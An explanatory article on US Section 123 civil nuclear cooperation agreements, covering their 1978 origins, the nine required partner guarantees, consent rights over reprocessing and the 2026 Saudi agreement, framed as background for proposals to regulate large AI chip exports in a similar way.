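# US Section 123 Nuclear Agreements and Proposals for an AI Chip Equivalent

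## What is a Section 123 agreement, and why is it compared with AI chip deals?

A Section 123 agreement is a bilateral agreement on civil nuclear energy that US law requires before American companies may export reactors, main reactor parts or reactor fuel to another country. It is named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lists what the other government must promise and what the President must show Congress before the agreement can take effect. The agreements have lately drawn attention outside the nuclear field because the United States also exports large numbers of the chips used to train and run AI models, and no comparable law governs those sales.

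### How a civil programme can lead towards a bomb

Reactors and bombs use the same few materials. The Atomic Energy Act calls the important ones "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. A country with a civil nuclear programme has lawful reasons to hold this material and may have lawful reasons to own the plants that make it.

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, and ordinary reactor fuel contains up to 5 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent, although the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that a bomb can work with less. Most of the heavier uranium-238 that a plant must remove to reach 90 per cent is already gone at 5 per cent. To make reactor fuel from natural uranium, the plant removes roughly 120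 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235 it keeps. Removing another 15 brings the product to 20 per cent, and removing about four more brings it to 90. The same machines, usually centrifuges, can do all of this. They also fit into small sites or underground halls, which makes a secret enrichment plant much harder to find than a secret reactor.

While uranium fuel is in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive waste products. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium. According to *Appendix I to Part 110* of the federal export rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the most common method is to dissolve the used fuel in nitric acid and then use a solvent to separate the uranium, plutonium and waste. The recovered plutonium can be used as fuel in a power reactor or as material for a bomb.

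A country that buys its fuel abroad and builds no enrichment or reprocessing plants can run reactors for decades without acquiring a means of making bomb material. Exporters still worry because a reactor programme trains engineers, leaves a growing stock of used fuel, and gives the government a respectable commercial reason to want such plants.

The main international limit is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, which involve keeping accounts of a country's nuclear material and sending inspectors to compare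 those accounts with the material on site.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, so a government can comply with it and still acquire the plants needed to make bomb material. In a Section 123 agreement, the partner makes further commitments directly to its supplier, the United States, which can stop deliveries.

### What the agreement does

A Section 123 agreement sets the terms on which the United States and another country may trade in nuclear goods and how long they may do so, most often 30 years. If the other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, the Atomic Energy Act requires the agreement to include nine guarantees. These include IAEA safeguards on all the country's nuclear material and a US right to block the reprocessing of fuel that came from the United States.

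A Section 123 agreement commits nobody to buy or sell anything. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), describes it as a framework that authorises cooperation without guaranteeing that any will follow. The Bush administration argued that an agreement with India would lead to sales of American reactors. The agreement entered into force in December 2008, but according to the Arms Control Association, no US company has sold India a reactor since. An agreement also leaves the United States free to refuse individual exports, because each one still needs its own licence or other authorisation.

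In American law, a Section 123 agreement is a congressional-executive agreement, so it does not need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, as a treaty under the Constitution does. The President concludes it under conditions that Congress set in ordinary legislation, and both houses then have a fixed period in which to object. An agreement that contains all nine guarantees may enter into force unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. If the President has exempted the agreement from any of the nine, Congress must enact a resolution in favour before it can enter into force.

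The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) describes Section 123 agreements as "congressionally-approved", which is only loosely accurate. Congress ordinarily doesn't need to vote to approve an agreement, and may just let the review period run out.

### Which exports need an agreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent federal agency that licenses nuclear exports, requires a Section 123 agreement for exports of complete reactors and of plants that produce special nuclear material. It also requires one for the material itself, including reactor fuel, above a very low limit. *Export licensing criteria*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets that limit at 0.003 "effective kilograms", a unit that counts low-enriched uranium at a small fraction of its weight. For plutonium, the limit is three grams.

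Four kinds of reactor part fall under the same rule:

- the pressure vessel that holds the core;
- the pumps or circulators that drive the primary coolant;
- the complete control rod system;
- the machines that load and unload fuel while the reactor is running.

The four major parts head the list of reactor equipment in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 110*. The seven categories further down include the zirconium tubes that encase fuel, steam generators and the drive mechanisms for control rods. A footnote to the rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets easier terms for these items when they are exported separately from the four major parts. The NRC still requires that IAEA safeguards apply to them, that nobody use them for a nuclear explosive and that the recipient not transfer them to another country without US consent. It does not require a Section 123 agreement. The same terms apply to deuterium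 and nuclear-grade graphite, two materials used in reactors.

Section 123 also does not cover most technical information. An American firm can share unclassified reactor designs or train foreign operators if the Secretary of Energy separately authorises it, whether or not the other country has an agreement. Section 123 does cover restricted data, a statutory category of information about designing nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

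Dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, need no agreement either. The Commerce Department licenses their export. Examples in the eCFR include bulk zirconium, process control systems and maraging steel, a very strong alloy that can go into centrifuge rotors. Exporting a reactor coolant pump requires an agreement while exporting this steel does not, so whether an export needs an agreement depends more on the type of item than on its usefulness to a weapons programme.

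### How many there are, and with whom

The table that Kerr and Nikitin updated in September 2026 lists 26 agreements. The partners are 23 individual states, Taiwan, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose single agreement covers 27 European countries. Counting those 27 individually gives a total of 50 countries plus Taiwan and the IAEA, which is the figure in a law firm's note on Mondaq.

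The partners include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but also Russia and China. India has an agreement although it has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Arab Emirates signed its first agreement in 2009 and Vietnam in 2014. Thailand's agreement is the most recent to enter into force, in July 2025. Four of the 26 agreements (Euratom, Japan, Morocco and Turkey) have passed the expiry dates in the table and continue under renewal clauses.

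### From negotiation to export

Section 123, as printed in the U.S. Code, divides the work among several parts of the government. With the licensing stage added, the usual order is this:

1. The State Department negotiates the text, with the Energy Department's technical help and concurrence.
2. The State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement on how the text meets the legal criteria.
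3. The Secretaries of State and Energy submit the text to the President, with the NRC's views.
4. The President determines in writing that the agreement will promote, and not unreasonably endanger, the common defence and security.
5. The two governments sign.
6. The President consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days.
7. Congress as a whole has a further 60 days in which to act.
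8. The agreement enters into force, unless Congress has enacted a resolution against it.
9. An exporter applies to the NRC for a licence.
10. The NRC checks the application against the export criteria and issues or refuses the licence.
11. The exporter ships the goods.

The waiting period in steps 6 and 7, called the layover, is counted in days of continuous session, so long adjournments of Congress make it last longer on the calendar. Formally, the President makes two submissions, first to the committees and later to Congress as a whole, but Kerr and Nikitin explain that presidents have in practice sent everything at the start and let the two periods run consecutively. Agreements that cover no reactor above five thermal megawatts, and no special nuclear material for use in such a reactor, skip the 60-day stage and go only to the committees. Five thermal megawatts is the output of a research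 reactor, so any agreement meant for power stations must go through both stages.

The newest agreement to go through these steps is with Saudi Arabia. The Saudi energy minister signed it on 22 July 2026, after his American counterpart, and the U.S. Department of Energy announced it that day in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. In early December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reported in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the agreement was expected to enter into force later that month.

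### Why the comparison with chips arises

Very large exports of AI chips can go ahead with a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. The licence terms are often not public, and no statute sets minimum conditions for such a deal. American law thus treats chips for a foreign data centre much like maraging steel and quite unlike a reactor. Yet a data centre, like a reactor, is a large installation with civil and military uses, and it stays in the host country after the sale. Nuclear agreements are also normally public. When the Saudi agreement first reached Congress as a classified document, AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) called that unusual, since the government had published earlier agreements and withheld only some annexes. The Saudi text was publicly available by 1 September, although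 two side letters remain secret. The contrast between chip and nuclear exports has led to proposals for an AI equivalent of Section 123, under which large chip exports would need a bilateral agreement with minimum published terms and review by Congress.

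## Why did Congress write the conditions into law in 1978?

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. American law at the time left most conditions of supply to the officials who negotiated each agreement. In 1978 Congress wrote the conditions into the Atomic Energy Act.

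### Atoms for Peace and the early agreements

After the Second World War, the United States at first kept its nuclear technology secret, but the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom developed bombs anyway. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different policy to the United Nations, called Atoms for Peace, a name that recent proposals for "Chips for Peace" echo. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy if they promised not to use the help to make weapons and accepted checks. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to allow this cooperation, and the IAEA was founded in 1957.

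The United States had negotiated 22 agreements by the end of 1955, and at one time had them with more than 40 countries, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The 1954 Act required only three guarantees from a partner: to maintain safeguards, to keep American exports out of atomic weapons, and not to pass on material or restricted data except as the agreement allowed. It did not require a partner to ask before reprocessing used fuel, or to accept inspection of plants it had built itself or bought elsewhere.

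Negotiators often obtained more than this minimum, and by 1978 most agreements gave the United States some control over the reprocessing of American fuel. The early agreements also provided for American inspections, but in 1963 the United States began to hand this work to the IAEA. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the non-nuclear-weapon states that joined it had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In countries that did not join, such as India, the IAEA could inspect only particular facilities or batches of material.

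### What India had promised

The Canadian reactor, CIRUS, stood at Trombay, near Bombay. It used heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so it could run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. India separated plutonium from the used fuel at a reprocessing plant. IAEA safeguards covered neither the reactor nor the plant. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified papers, describes the safeguards on CIRUS as lax.

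The United States agreed in 1956 to provide the heavy water, according to Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test. The sale contract dates from 16 March 1960. A State Department telegram (1970) quotes the clause that limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

That clause did not mention explosions. This mattered in the 1960s because American scientists were studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. A government could claim that a nuclear explosive was peaceful because it meant to move earth with it, even though the same device could destroy a city.

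In November 1970, American officials told India that using the plutonium for a "peaceful nuclear explosion" would be incompatible with the supply agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to a report on the declassified record by Firstpost, an Indian news site. India then called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The American contribution was awkward for Washington afterwards, and an official document that the NRC has since released contains a complaint that the Canadians had "taken pains" to mention the American heavy water in public.

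Although India called its test peaceful, it lost much of the foreign technical help that had kept its civil nuclear programme going, the National Security Archive notes, and Canada suspended nuclear cooperation. But the United States had supplied material on a promise whose meaning the two governments disputed, and the Atomic Energy Act had no rule for stopping exports after a test.

### Ford, Carter and the road to a statute

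Until India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States had relied mainly on other governments' commitments. Afterward, it paid more attention to what they were able to build. The Ford administration opened talks with other supplier countries on common export rules, which the IAEA published in February 1978. Congress amended the foreign aid law in 1975 and 1976 to cut off some aid to countries that traded in reprocessing equipment, or in enrichment equipment outside safeguards.

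President Ford also wanted the United States to remain a supplier. A draft letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1976) papers described the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act, a bill to expand American enrichment, as "the most important step" towards non-proliferation. A country that could count on buying fuel would have less reason to make its own. In October 1976 Ford also linked commercial reprocessing in the United States to the spread of weapons.

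In April 1977 President Carter postponed American commercial reprocessing indefinitely and slowed work on breeder reactors, which produce plutonium. His administration also embargoed significant exports of separated plutonium and kept the existing embargo on enrichment and reprocessing plants. He hoped other governments would adopt similar policies, but most reacted badly, especially those that had spent heavily on plutonium fuel because they had little oil or coal of their own.

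Meanwhile, Congress was expanding a bill that had begun in 1975 as a modest plan to reorganise the government's export work. The bill contained a full set of export conditions by the time the House passed it, 411 to 0, in September 1977. The Senate passed its own version, 88 to 3, in February 1978, and the House accepted the Senate's changes two days later. Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* on 10 March.

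Carter's one objection was that the Act let Congress block various executive decisions by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that the president cannot veto. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, he refused to concede that Congress could overturn authorised executive actions in this way. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* largely supported his position, and Kerr and Nikitin describe such a resolution as arguably unconstitutional today.

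### What the Act changed

The Act strengthened the three existing guarantees and added six more, making the nine that the Saudi agreement must contain. It also added rules for individual exports.

| Matter | Before the 1978 Act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | On American exports | For non-nuclear-weapon states, IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities |
| Explosives | No use for atomic weapons | No use for any nuclear explosive device or other military purpose |
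| Reprocessing | No statutory requirement, though most agreements gave some control over American fuel | US approval for American fuel and for any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor |
| Return of exports | No statutory requirement | US right to demand them back if a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a device or ends IAEA safeguards |
| Export licences | No statutory list of non-proliferation criteria | Six criteria, plus safeguards on all peaceful activities in non-nuclear-weapon states |
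| Cutoff of exports | No rule in the Atomic Energy Act | Exports stop after specified conduct, unless the President waives the cutoff |
| Congress | Review of proposed agreements | Review also of cutoff waivers and of exports that the President authorises after the NRC has declined to license them |

The change to the rule on explosives directly addressed India's argument by making a government's reason for wanting a nuclear explosive device irrelevant. The State Department had used almost the same wording in 1970, when it objected to work on any such device regardless of the stated application.

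The safeguards condition covered the kind of plant that India had built for itself. A non-nuclear-weapon state that kept any peaceful nuclear activity outside IAEA inspection would lose access to American reactors and fuel. To give buyers time to adjust, Congress applied the condition only to exports from about September 1979 or March 1980, depending on the dates of the application and the first shipment. GAO pointed out that the condition required full safeguards only at the time of an export, while parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty commit to keeping them.

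The wider consent rights applied to fuel used in American equipment as well as to American fuel. If a partner bought an American reactor and loaded it with French fuel, it would need US permission to reprocess that fuel. Few agreements in force in 1978 gave the United States this right.

Each cutoff depends on a finding by the President, who can also waive it subject to review by Congress, so the cutoffs are not automatic, although people often describe them that way. They apply only to conduct after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not trigger one. The long dispute over fuel for India's Tarapur power station was instead about the new safeguards condition.

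As an incentive for buyers to accept the restrictions, Congress told the President to seek an international fuel authority and to propose a stockpile of reactor fuel for countries with good non-proliferation policies. To benefit, a non-nuclear-weapon state could not build new enrichment or reprocessing plants under its own control. That condition is close to the promise now known as the gold standard, but Congress attached it to the fuel offer and left it out of the requirements for Section 123 agreements. By 1981 GAO could find no tangible results from the fuel talks, so buyers had received the restrictions without the main incentive.

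### Euratom refuses

When the Act passed, the United States already had agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA. Congress ordered the President to start renegotiating them immediately, but set no deadline and no general penalty for refusal. It also stated that cooperation under the old agreements could continue.

However, the NRC had to apply the new export criteria to each licence, whatever the terms of the older agreement. The United States could therefore press for new terms without formally changing an agreement, because it could refuse the next shipment.

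Euratom was the hardest case because its agreements, from 1958 to 1960, did not give the United States the general right to approve the reprocessing of American fuel that the new criteria required. Congress allowed exports to continue for 30 days, and for another 23 months if a partner agreed to negotiate. After that the President could extend the exemption a year at a time.

The IAEA, whose agreement had a similar gap, accepted and soon negotiated an amendment. Euratom declined, and the United States stopped licensing exports to it. In July 1978 Euratom offered to "discuss" its agreements, on condition that talks about reprocessing wait until an international study of the fuel cycle had finished. The Carter administration accepted the offer, and exports resumed. The United States treated the discussions as negotiations, while Euratom maintained that it had not begun to negotiate.

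The delay helped the Europeans. Carter had launched the study in 1977, hoping for agreement on safer ways to use nuclear energy. It ended in February 1980 with the conclusion that reprocessing and recycling plutonium created no greater proliferation risk than the alternatives. Carter extended Euratom's exemption that month, and the annual extensions continued until the two sides signed a new agreement in November 1995. It entered into force in April 1996, eighteen years after Congress ordered the renegotiation. The United States obtained its consent right over reprocessing but, in the same agreement, gave long-term advance consent for reprocessing in Europe.

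Other partners moved slowly too. By January 1981 only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA had revised agreements that had been through Congress, and American officials had chosen to start with the partners most likely to agree. Australia and Canada had strict policies of their own and insisted on reciprocity, so the United States would have to ask them before reprocessing their uranium.

### What the law cost

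Critics thought the United States had damaged its own position. Foreign buyers had signed long agreements and built power stations around American fuel, and now Congress was changing the conditions of delivery. European officials told GAO that the United States was constantly "ratcheting" its terms. Japanese and Korean officials had similar worries about export licences. Taiwan had bought all six of its reactors from American firms. In 1980 it invited international bids for the first time, and it wanted each bidder's government to commit to issuing the export licences.

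American companies may also have lost at least one sale. Argentina, which had not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, bought a reactor vessel and other parts from a German firm. An American company had been a leading contender for the contract, which American industry officials valued at $60 million.

Most of the decline in the American share of reactor exports came before the Act. American firms supplied 86 per cent of the reactor capacity exported within the non-communist world in 1970–73, 45 per cent in 1974–77 and 39 per cent in 1978–80. French and German competitors had grown partly by licensing American technology, and orders had slumped worldwide since 1974. Complaints that the United States was an unreliable supplier also predated the Act. In 1974 it had stopped taking new orders for enrichment, which helped to push Brazil into a large deal with West Germany the next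 year.

GAO concluded that American companies were at some disadvantage but that nobody could measure how much of it the Act caused. The Commerce Department thought GAO had understated the Act's effect, arguing that in a competitive market each extra difficulty hurts the seller even if no single one explains a lost order. That argument seems fair, but it does not support blaming the Act for most of the fall in market share.

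The record only partly supports the idea that a supplier can impose new terms by itself. The United States could withhold its own goods, and GAO found no country seeking a first agreement that had clearly given up because of the new conditions. The closest case was Israel, which had initialled a draft in 1976, received a revised one in 1979 and then declined to conclude an agreement "at this time". Euratom had more room to resist because European countries were building their own enrichment plants. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign capacity could replace all the enrichment the United States was selling abroad, and it doubted that export bans would persuade reluctant partners to negotiate.

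Carter had predicted that America's friends would "ultimately join us", and on safeguards they eventually did. In 1992 the main supplier countries agreed to require IAEA safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful nuclear activities before making significant new exports to it. A buyer could then no longer avoid the condition by choosing a French or German reactor over an American one.

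## What must a partner country promise?

Section 123a requires each agreement to state its scope and duration and to contain the terms in its paragraphs (1) to (9). Seven of the nine paragraphs create three kinds of duty:

- limits on use: paragraph (3) bars explosive and military uses;
- consent rights: under paragraphs (5), (7) and (8), the partner must ask the United States before it passes material on, enriches or reprocesses it, or stores the most dangerous kinds;
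- duties of custody: under paragraphs (1), (2) and (6), the partner must keep material under safeguards and guard it.

Paragraph (4) gives the United States a remedy, the right of return. Paragraph (9) applies all the other terms to plants and material that a partner makes with sensitive American know-how.

Published summaries don't always follow the numbering in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Kerr and Nikitin, for example, combine paragraphs (3) and (4), so their list has eight entries.

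### Safeguards and peaceful use: paragraphs (1) to (4)

Under paragraph (1), the partner guarantees safeguards on all nuclear material and equipment it receives, and on any special nuclear material it uses in that equipment or produces with it. The guarantee lasts for as long as the partner controls the items, even if the agreement has expired or one side has ended it. A power reactor can run for 60 years, twice as long as most agreements, and its plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. Without paragraph (1), a government could wait for the agreement to expire and then refuse inspections.

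Paragraph (2) applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, but it covers much more of their nuclear activity than paragraph (1) does. IAEA safeguards must apply to all nuclear material in all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including any that it controls abroad. This includes material in a plant that has no American parts and runs on uranium from the partner's own mines. Paragraph (2) is legally weaker than paragraph (1), because it is only a condition of continued American supply and doesn't bind the partner once supply has stopped.

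Paragraph (3) bars the partner from using American exports for a nuclear explosive device, for research on one, or for "any other military purpose". The ban has no end date and covers material, equipment and sensitive nuclear technology, as well as any special nuclear material produced with them. Standard IAEA agreements let a country withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine, but paragraph (3) forbids such uses of American civil exports. The United States covers naval reactors in separate agreements, such as its 2021 agreement with Australia and the United Kingdom on naval propulsion information.

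Paragraph (4) lets the United States demand the return of its exports, and of any special nuclear material the partner has produced with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device or "terminates or abrogates" an IAEA safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association describes these conditions differently, as detonating a device made with material produced under the agreement, or violating a safeguards agreement. The statute covers any nuclear explosive device the partner detonates, whatever the source of the material, but it does not cover every safeguards violation. If a country hides some material from inspectors while keeping its safeguards agreement in force, paragraph (4) alone would not let the United States recall its exports.

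### Later steps and copied plants: paragraphs (5) to (9)

A trusted partner might resell American material to a buyer the United States doesn't trust. Under paragraph (5), the partner needs US consent before it transfers material, restricted data, reactors or fuel-cycle plants out of its control. The same rule covers special nuclear material the partner produces using them. It also bars transfers to "unauthorized persons", even inside the partner's own borders.

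Safeguards can show that material has gone missing but don't prevent theft, so paragraph (6) requires "adequate physical security" for American nuclear material and for special nuclear material that the partner uses or produces with American exports. The paragraph sets no standard for what is adequate.

Paragraph (7) contains the consent right that has caused the most argument. The partner may not enrich or reprocess covered material without prior US approval. It also needs approval for any other change to the "form or content" of plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 per cent, or anything that has been in a reactor. A factory can therefore press fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel pellets without US approval, but it needs approval to cut up used fuel or turn separated plutonium into new fuel.

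Paragraph (7) lets the United States object before a partner country builds up a stock of separated plutonium. Without this right, a government could do so under IAEA inspection and would already have the material for a bomb when it expelled the inspectors.

Congress required prior approval for enrichment but allowed American officials to grant it. The Saudi agreement allows enrichment of covered uranium "if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. According to the Arms Control Association, the text limits enrichment to 5 per cent uranium-235 in any Saudi plant that uses American technology. The two governments could raise the limit to 20 per cent after another study. These terms are compatible with paragraph (7) because Saudi Arabia would still need American approval.

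Under paragraph (8), the partner must promise to store plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 per cent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance. The promise covers material that the United States has supplied or that the partner has "recovered" from American fuel or from fuel used in an American reactor. Plutonium in used fuel counts as recovered only once a plant has separated it, so an ordinary storage pond for used fuel does not need approval under this paragraph. A store of Saudi uranium enriched to exactly 20 per cent would not need approval either, because the paragraph applies only above that level.

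Paragraph (9) covers plants that a partner builds using "sensitive nuclear technology" from the United States. The term broadly means non-public information that is important for building or running enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants. If the partner used such information to build a second plant without any American equipment, that plant and the special nuclear material it produced would still be subject to all the other requirements.

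The Arms Control Association summarises paragraph (9) as covering everything that a partner produces or builds as a result of the agreement. The statute is narrower, because the paragraph applies only if sensitive nuclear technology is transferred. If a partner learned to build ordinary reactors by working with American firms, paragraph (9) would not cover its next reactor.

Paragraph (9) has had little to apply to so far, because the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Saudi agreement could lead to the first such transfer. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association warns that information could still leak through the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator or Saudi Arabia's required declarations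 to the IAEA. If a second plant appeared later, the United States would need evidence that its builders had used American technology, which could be hard to obtain if engineers had worked from memory.

### How the obligations follow the material

Section 123 requires a partner country's promises to cover special nuclear material "produced through the use of" American exports. This includes plutonium made from American fuel in any reactor, and plutonium made in an American reactor from any fuel. Without this requirement, a government that had promised only to use American uranium peacefully might argue that the plutonium from its reactor was its own, since the United States had never supplied any.

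Section 123 gives the United States no consent right if neither the fuel nor the reactor has an American connection. Paragraph (7) does not cover French fuel in a French reactor, for example, even if an American reactor stands next to it. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the French reactor must still be under IAEA safeguards, because paragraph (2) covers the country's whole peaceful nuclear programme. The United States can therefore insist on inspections for far more material than its consent right over reprocessing covers.

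Atoms from different suppliers look the same, so governments keep accounts of which quantities are subject to which agreement. One batch can carry obligations to more than one supplier. If Australia mined the uranium and the United States enriched it, the owner may need consent from both before reprocessing it.

### One load of fuel

For example, a power company in a non-nuclear-weapon state might buy low-enriched fuel from the United States for a non-American reactor, and later want a plant in a third country to reprocess it. Paragraphs (1), (2), (3) and (6) apply the whole time the fuel is in the partner country. The table shows what each step adds.

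| Step | What applies | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel arrives | Safeguards, peaceful use and physical security under (1), (2), (3) and (6) | Nobody further; the NRC has already licensed the export |
| The reactor irradiates the fuel | The same duties now also cover the new plutonium | Nobody |
| The company stores the used fuel in a pond | The same duties; (8) does not apply because nobody has separated the plutonium | Nobody |
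| The company proposes to ship the used fuel abroad | Paragraph (5) | The United States |
| The foreign plant proposes to reprocess it | Paragraph (7) | The United States |
| Somebody must store the separated plutonium | Paragraph (8) | The United States, which approves the facility |
| The partner wants the plutonium back as new fuel | Paragraph (7) for making the fuel and (5) for moving it | The United States |

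Paragraph (7) does not require consent for irradiation, even though irradiation changes the content of the fuel, because the stricter rule on "form or content" applies to low-enriched uranium only once it has been irradiated. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which Kerr and Nikitin quote, states this more directly by excluding irradiation from its ban on altering material.

The company's own government makes the request, and the United States gives its consent through a subsequent arrangement under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Secretary of Energy must determine that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security" and publish that finding in the *Federal Register*. The arrangement can't take effect for at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also send a report to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and then wait 15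 days of continuous session. Congress doesn't have to vote, but the waiting period gives it a chance to object before the fuel leaves.

Officials must examine the risk more closely for newer foreign plants. If a plant had not reprocessed power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their main consideration must be "timely warning", meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make the material into a bomb. This test is demanding because a well-prepared government might need only weeks to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts. For plants that were reprocessing before that date, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" the same conditions.

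Japan made the first request of this kind. In August 1978 the Energy Department told the two committees that Japan wanted to send used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, and the United States approved. Similar arrangements followed until 1988, when the two governments revised their agreement and the United States gave 30 years' advance consent for shipments of used fuel to Europe. Shipping the separated plutonium back to Japan by sea needed its own approval, which the Energy Department gave in advance, effective October 1988.

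Advance consent saves a buyer from planning a reprocessing programme around approvals that may not come. But American officials then judge the risk only once, and their decision may stand for decades. Under the more cautious agreement with India, the United States consents to reprocessing, but India must first build a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed in July 2010 covers procedures at two new plants and allows American officials to inspect their physical protection. Any further plant for fuel from American-supplied reactors would need a new arrangement, which the President would have to submit to Congress.

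Under South Korea's agreement, a high-level commission of the two governments may agree to let South Korea enrich uranium to less than 20 per cent. The United States had long opposed using this option, but President Trump changed that policy in November 2025. By September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme that would not use American technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

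### How nuclear-weapon states are treated

Paragraphs (2) and (4) do not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states. China, for example, need not put all its civil nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and the statute does not require its agreement to give the United States a right of return after a nuclear test. Full safeguards are meant to show that a country isn't diverting material to make bombs, so they would have less purpose in a country that already makes them lawfully under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

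The other seven paragraphs do apply to nuclear-weapon states. China and Russia must accept the American consent rights and keep supplied goods out of explosives and other military uses. The only exception in paragraph (3) is for a separate class of military agreements under Section 91(c) of the Act, codified as section 2121(c), through which the United States can help allies with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) includes an exception for nuclear-weapon states in its version of the paragraph, but the statute does not.

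For a nuclear-weapon state, the promises apply only to goods with an American connection. Such a state could buy American fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons without breaking any of the promises.

India is a harder case because it has nuclear weapons but is not one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Paragraph (2) therefore required safeguards on its entire nuclear programme, which India would not accept. In 2006 Congress passed a separate law, the Hyde Act, which let the President waive several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act for India alone.

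### When the President may leave out a requirement

Section 123 also lets the President exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements by determining that including that requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would endanger the country's defence and security in some other way.

The test is whether keeping a requirement would cause harm beyond displeasing the partner or losing orders for American companies. A President could argue, for example, that insisting on one requirement would end the negotiations and lead the country to buy from a supplier with weaker controls. Section 123 doesn't require another agency to confirm the finding, so the President would judge whether that prediction is right. The stronger restraint is political, because Congress must vote to approve an exempted agreement.

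According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement in force relies on this power. India's exemption came from a separate US statute. The Saudi agreement uses no exemption, so the administration's position is that the agreement meets all nine requirements.

### What the nine do not require

The Saudi agreement can meet all nine requirements and still be controversial because they don't include two commitments that many members of Congress want.

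Section 123 does not require a partner to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and undeclared sites. Paragraph (2) requires only IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities. Most partners have accepted the protocol anyway. Kerr and Nikitin list Argentina and Brazil as the only governments with active agreements that have not brought one into force. Saudi Arabia would be the third. A defence law for fiscal year 2020 requires the President to send Congress a report defending any agreement with a new partner that lacks the protocol before the agreement can proceed. The Trump administration sent one for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

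The other promise is a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, known as the gold standard. The statute gives the United States a veto over what happens to material with an American connection, but a partner can build its own enrichment plant or buy one from another country. If the plant used neither American technology nor covered uranium, the partner would need no US approval under paragraph (7). A non-nuclear-weapon state would still have to accept IAEA safeguards on the plant to keep its American supplies.

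None of the nine requirements makes a partner wait before enriching uranium that has no American connection, which could matter in Saudi Arabia. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that if the joint study does not support an American-built enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years. The Arms Control Association suspects that the details are in one of the two secret side letters. If the report is right, the two governments negotiated this wait in addition to the nine requirements.

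## Who checks that the promises are kept, and could chips be checked the same way?

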